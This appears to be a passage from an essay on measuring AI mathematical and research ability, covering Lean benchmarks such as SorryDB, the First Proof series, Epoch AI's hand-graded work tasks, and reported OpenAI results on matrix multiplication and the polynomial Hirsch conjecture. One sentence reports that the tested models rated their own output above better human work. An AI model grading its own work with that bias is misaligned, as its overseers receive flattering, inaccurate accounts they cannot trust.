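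*SorryDB* (2026) tests systems on unfinished proofs from real Lean projects. It collects places where Lean users have left the placeholder "sorry" and keeps adding new ones, so the answers are less likely to be in a model's training data. In the first experiments an AI agent did best, but other language models, specialised provers and even a fixed list of Lean's built-in commands solved some tasks that the agent missed. A Lean user would therefore benefit from trying several tools, as Isabelle users did in 2010.

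A failure on an unfinished proof in a project is harder to interpret than a failure on a contest problem, because the statement may be false or the step may depend on a lemma that nobody has proved yet. Evaluators could learn more by counting only the proofs that the project's members later complete without changing the statement.

The First Proof series tests AI systems on unpublished research. It began in February 2026 with ten questions that had come up in the organisers' own work. The organisers had proofs of all ten but at first released them only in encrypted form, so that systems could not look them up. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia solved six of the ten according to most of the experts consulted, though the experts disagreed about one of the six. OpenAI at first thought that six of its model's proofs were probably right,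 but later concluded that one of them was wrong.

Seven months earlier, Seed-Prover had solved 99.6% of the miniF2F test problems. Even after one system had achieved this nearly perfect contest score, AI still failed on many questions that working mathematicians had answered. The gap between the two figures does not measure how much harder research is, because they come from different systems and miniF2F uses formal proofs. OpenAI's change of mind also shows how much the results depended on the assessment. In February the companies arranged their own assessments, whereas in the October round thirty specialists graded anonymised proofs.

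Two models with similar benchmark scores can also differ widely in ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data center.

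On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. Contest problems can hardly reveal the last weakness, because someone else has already decided what is worth proving. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to let a model grade itself. Epoch mainly studies trends in AI, so the 17-point gap does not measure the difference between the two models' ability to prove theorems.

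### Open problems as evidence

A model's training data can't contain a solution to an unsolved problem, although a forgotten paper sometimes turns out to have one. The 1,642 open conjectures in *Formal Conjectures*, many of them by Erdős, can therefore serve as tests, and even the strongest systems have plenty of room to improve on them.

Two results that OpenAI released on 24 November 2026 show what this kind of evidence can establish. One concerns multiplying square matrices, which are tables of numbers with as many rows as columns. The school method takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n matrices. The exponent of matrix multiplication is, roughly, the lowest power of n that any method can achieve for very large matrices. Decades of research had lowered the best known upper bound from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the exponent to be 2.

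Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI's system proved the exponent is exactly 9/4. The prevailing opinion was that it was 2, and a model that merely repeated that opinion would have tried to prove it. With an exponent of 9/4, doubling the matrices' width and height multiplies the work by 2^(9/4), or about 4.8, compared with 8 for the school method and 4 if the exponent had been 2. In October, OpenAI published a method that achieves 9/4, and outside researchers have since re-proved that part. The November paper adds an argument that no method can do better, and OpenAI has formalised the exponent in Lean.

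The other result concerns polyhedra, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. On an ordinary cube, a path of at most three edges joins any two corners. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that the length of the shortest path between two corners never exceeds a fixed power of the number of flat sides. This matters for optimisation because the simplex method, a standard way of finding the best solution under a set of constraints, moves from corner to corner along the edges. OpenAI's system disproved the conjecture, and the disproof passed Lean's check. Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts the conjecture as one of the two big open problems in optimisation.

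These proofs show that the system can solve some very hard problems, whatever it scores on a benchmark. This evidence does not depend on the size of a test or the accuracy of a scoring program, and a valid proof remains valid however many earlier attempts failed. People must still check that each formal statement matches the intended problem. Aristotle's proof of Erdős Problem 124, for example, settled only an easier version. A mismatch is less of a worry for a famous conjecture that specialists have studied for years than for an obscure one.

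A success rate can't be calculated from a list of solved problems unless the failed attempts are reported too. Famous results are also weak evidence of how much such results cost to obtain, or of whether a system that anyone can buy would have found them.

Adamczewski and Bloom did report the failures on their 68 open Erdős problems, of which GPT-6 Astra solved two. If those problems were a random sample of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval for Astra's success rate would be wide, from under 1% to about 10%. Even a range that wide can't be calculated from OpenAI's two theorems without a count of the problems its system failed to solve.
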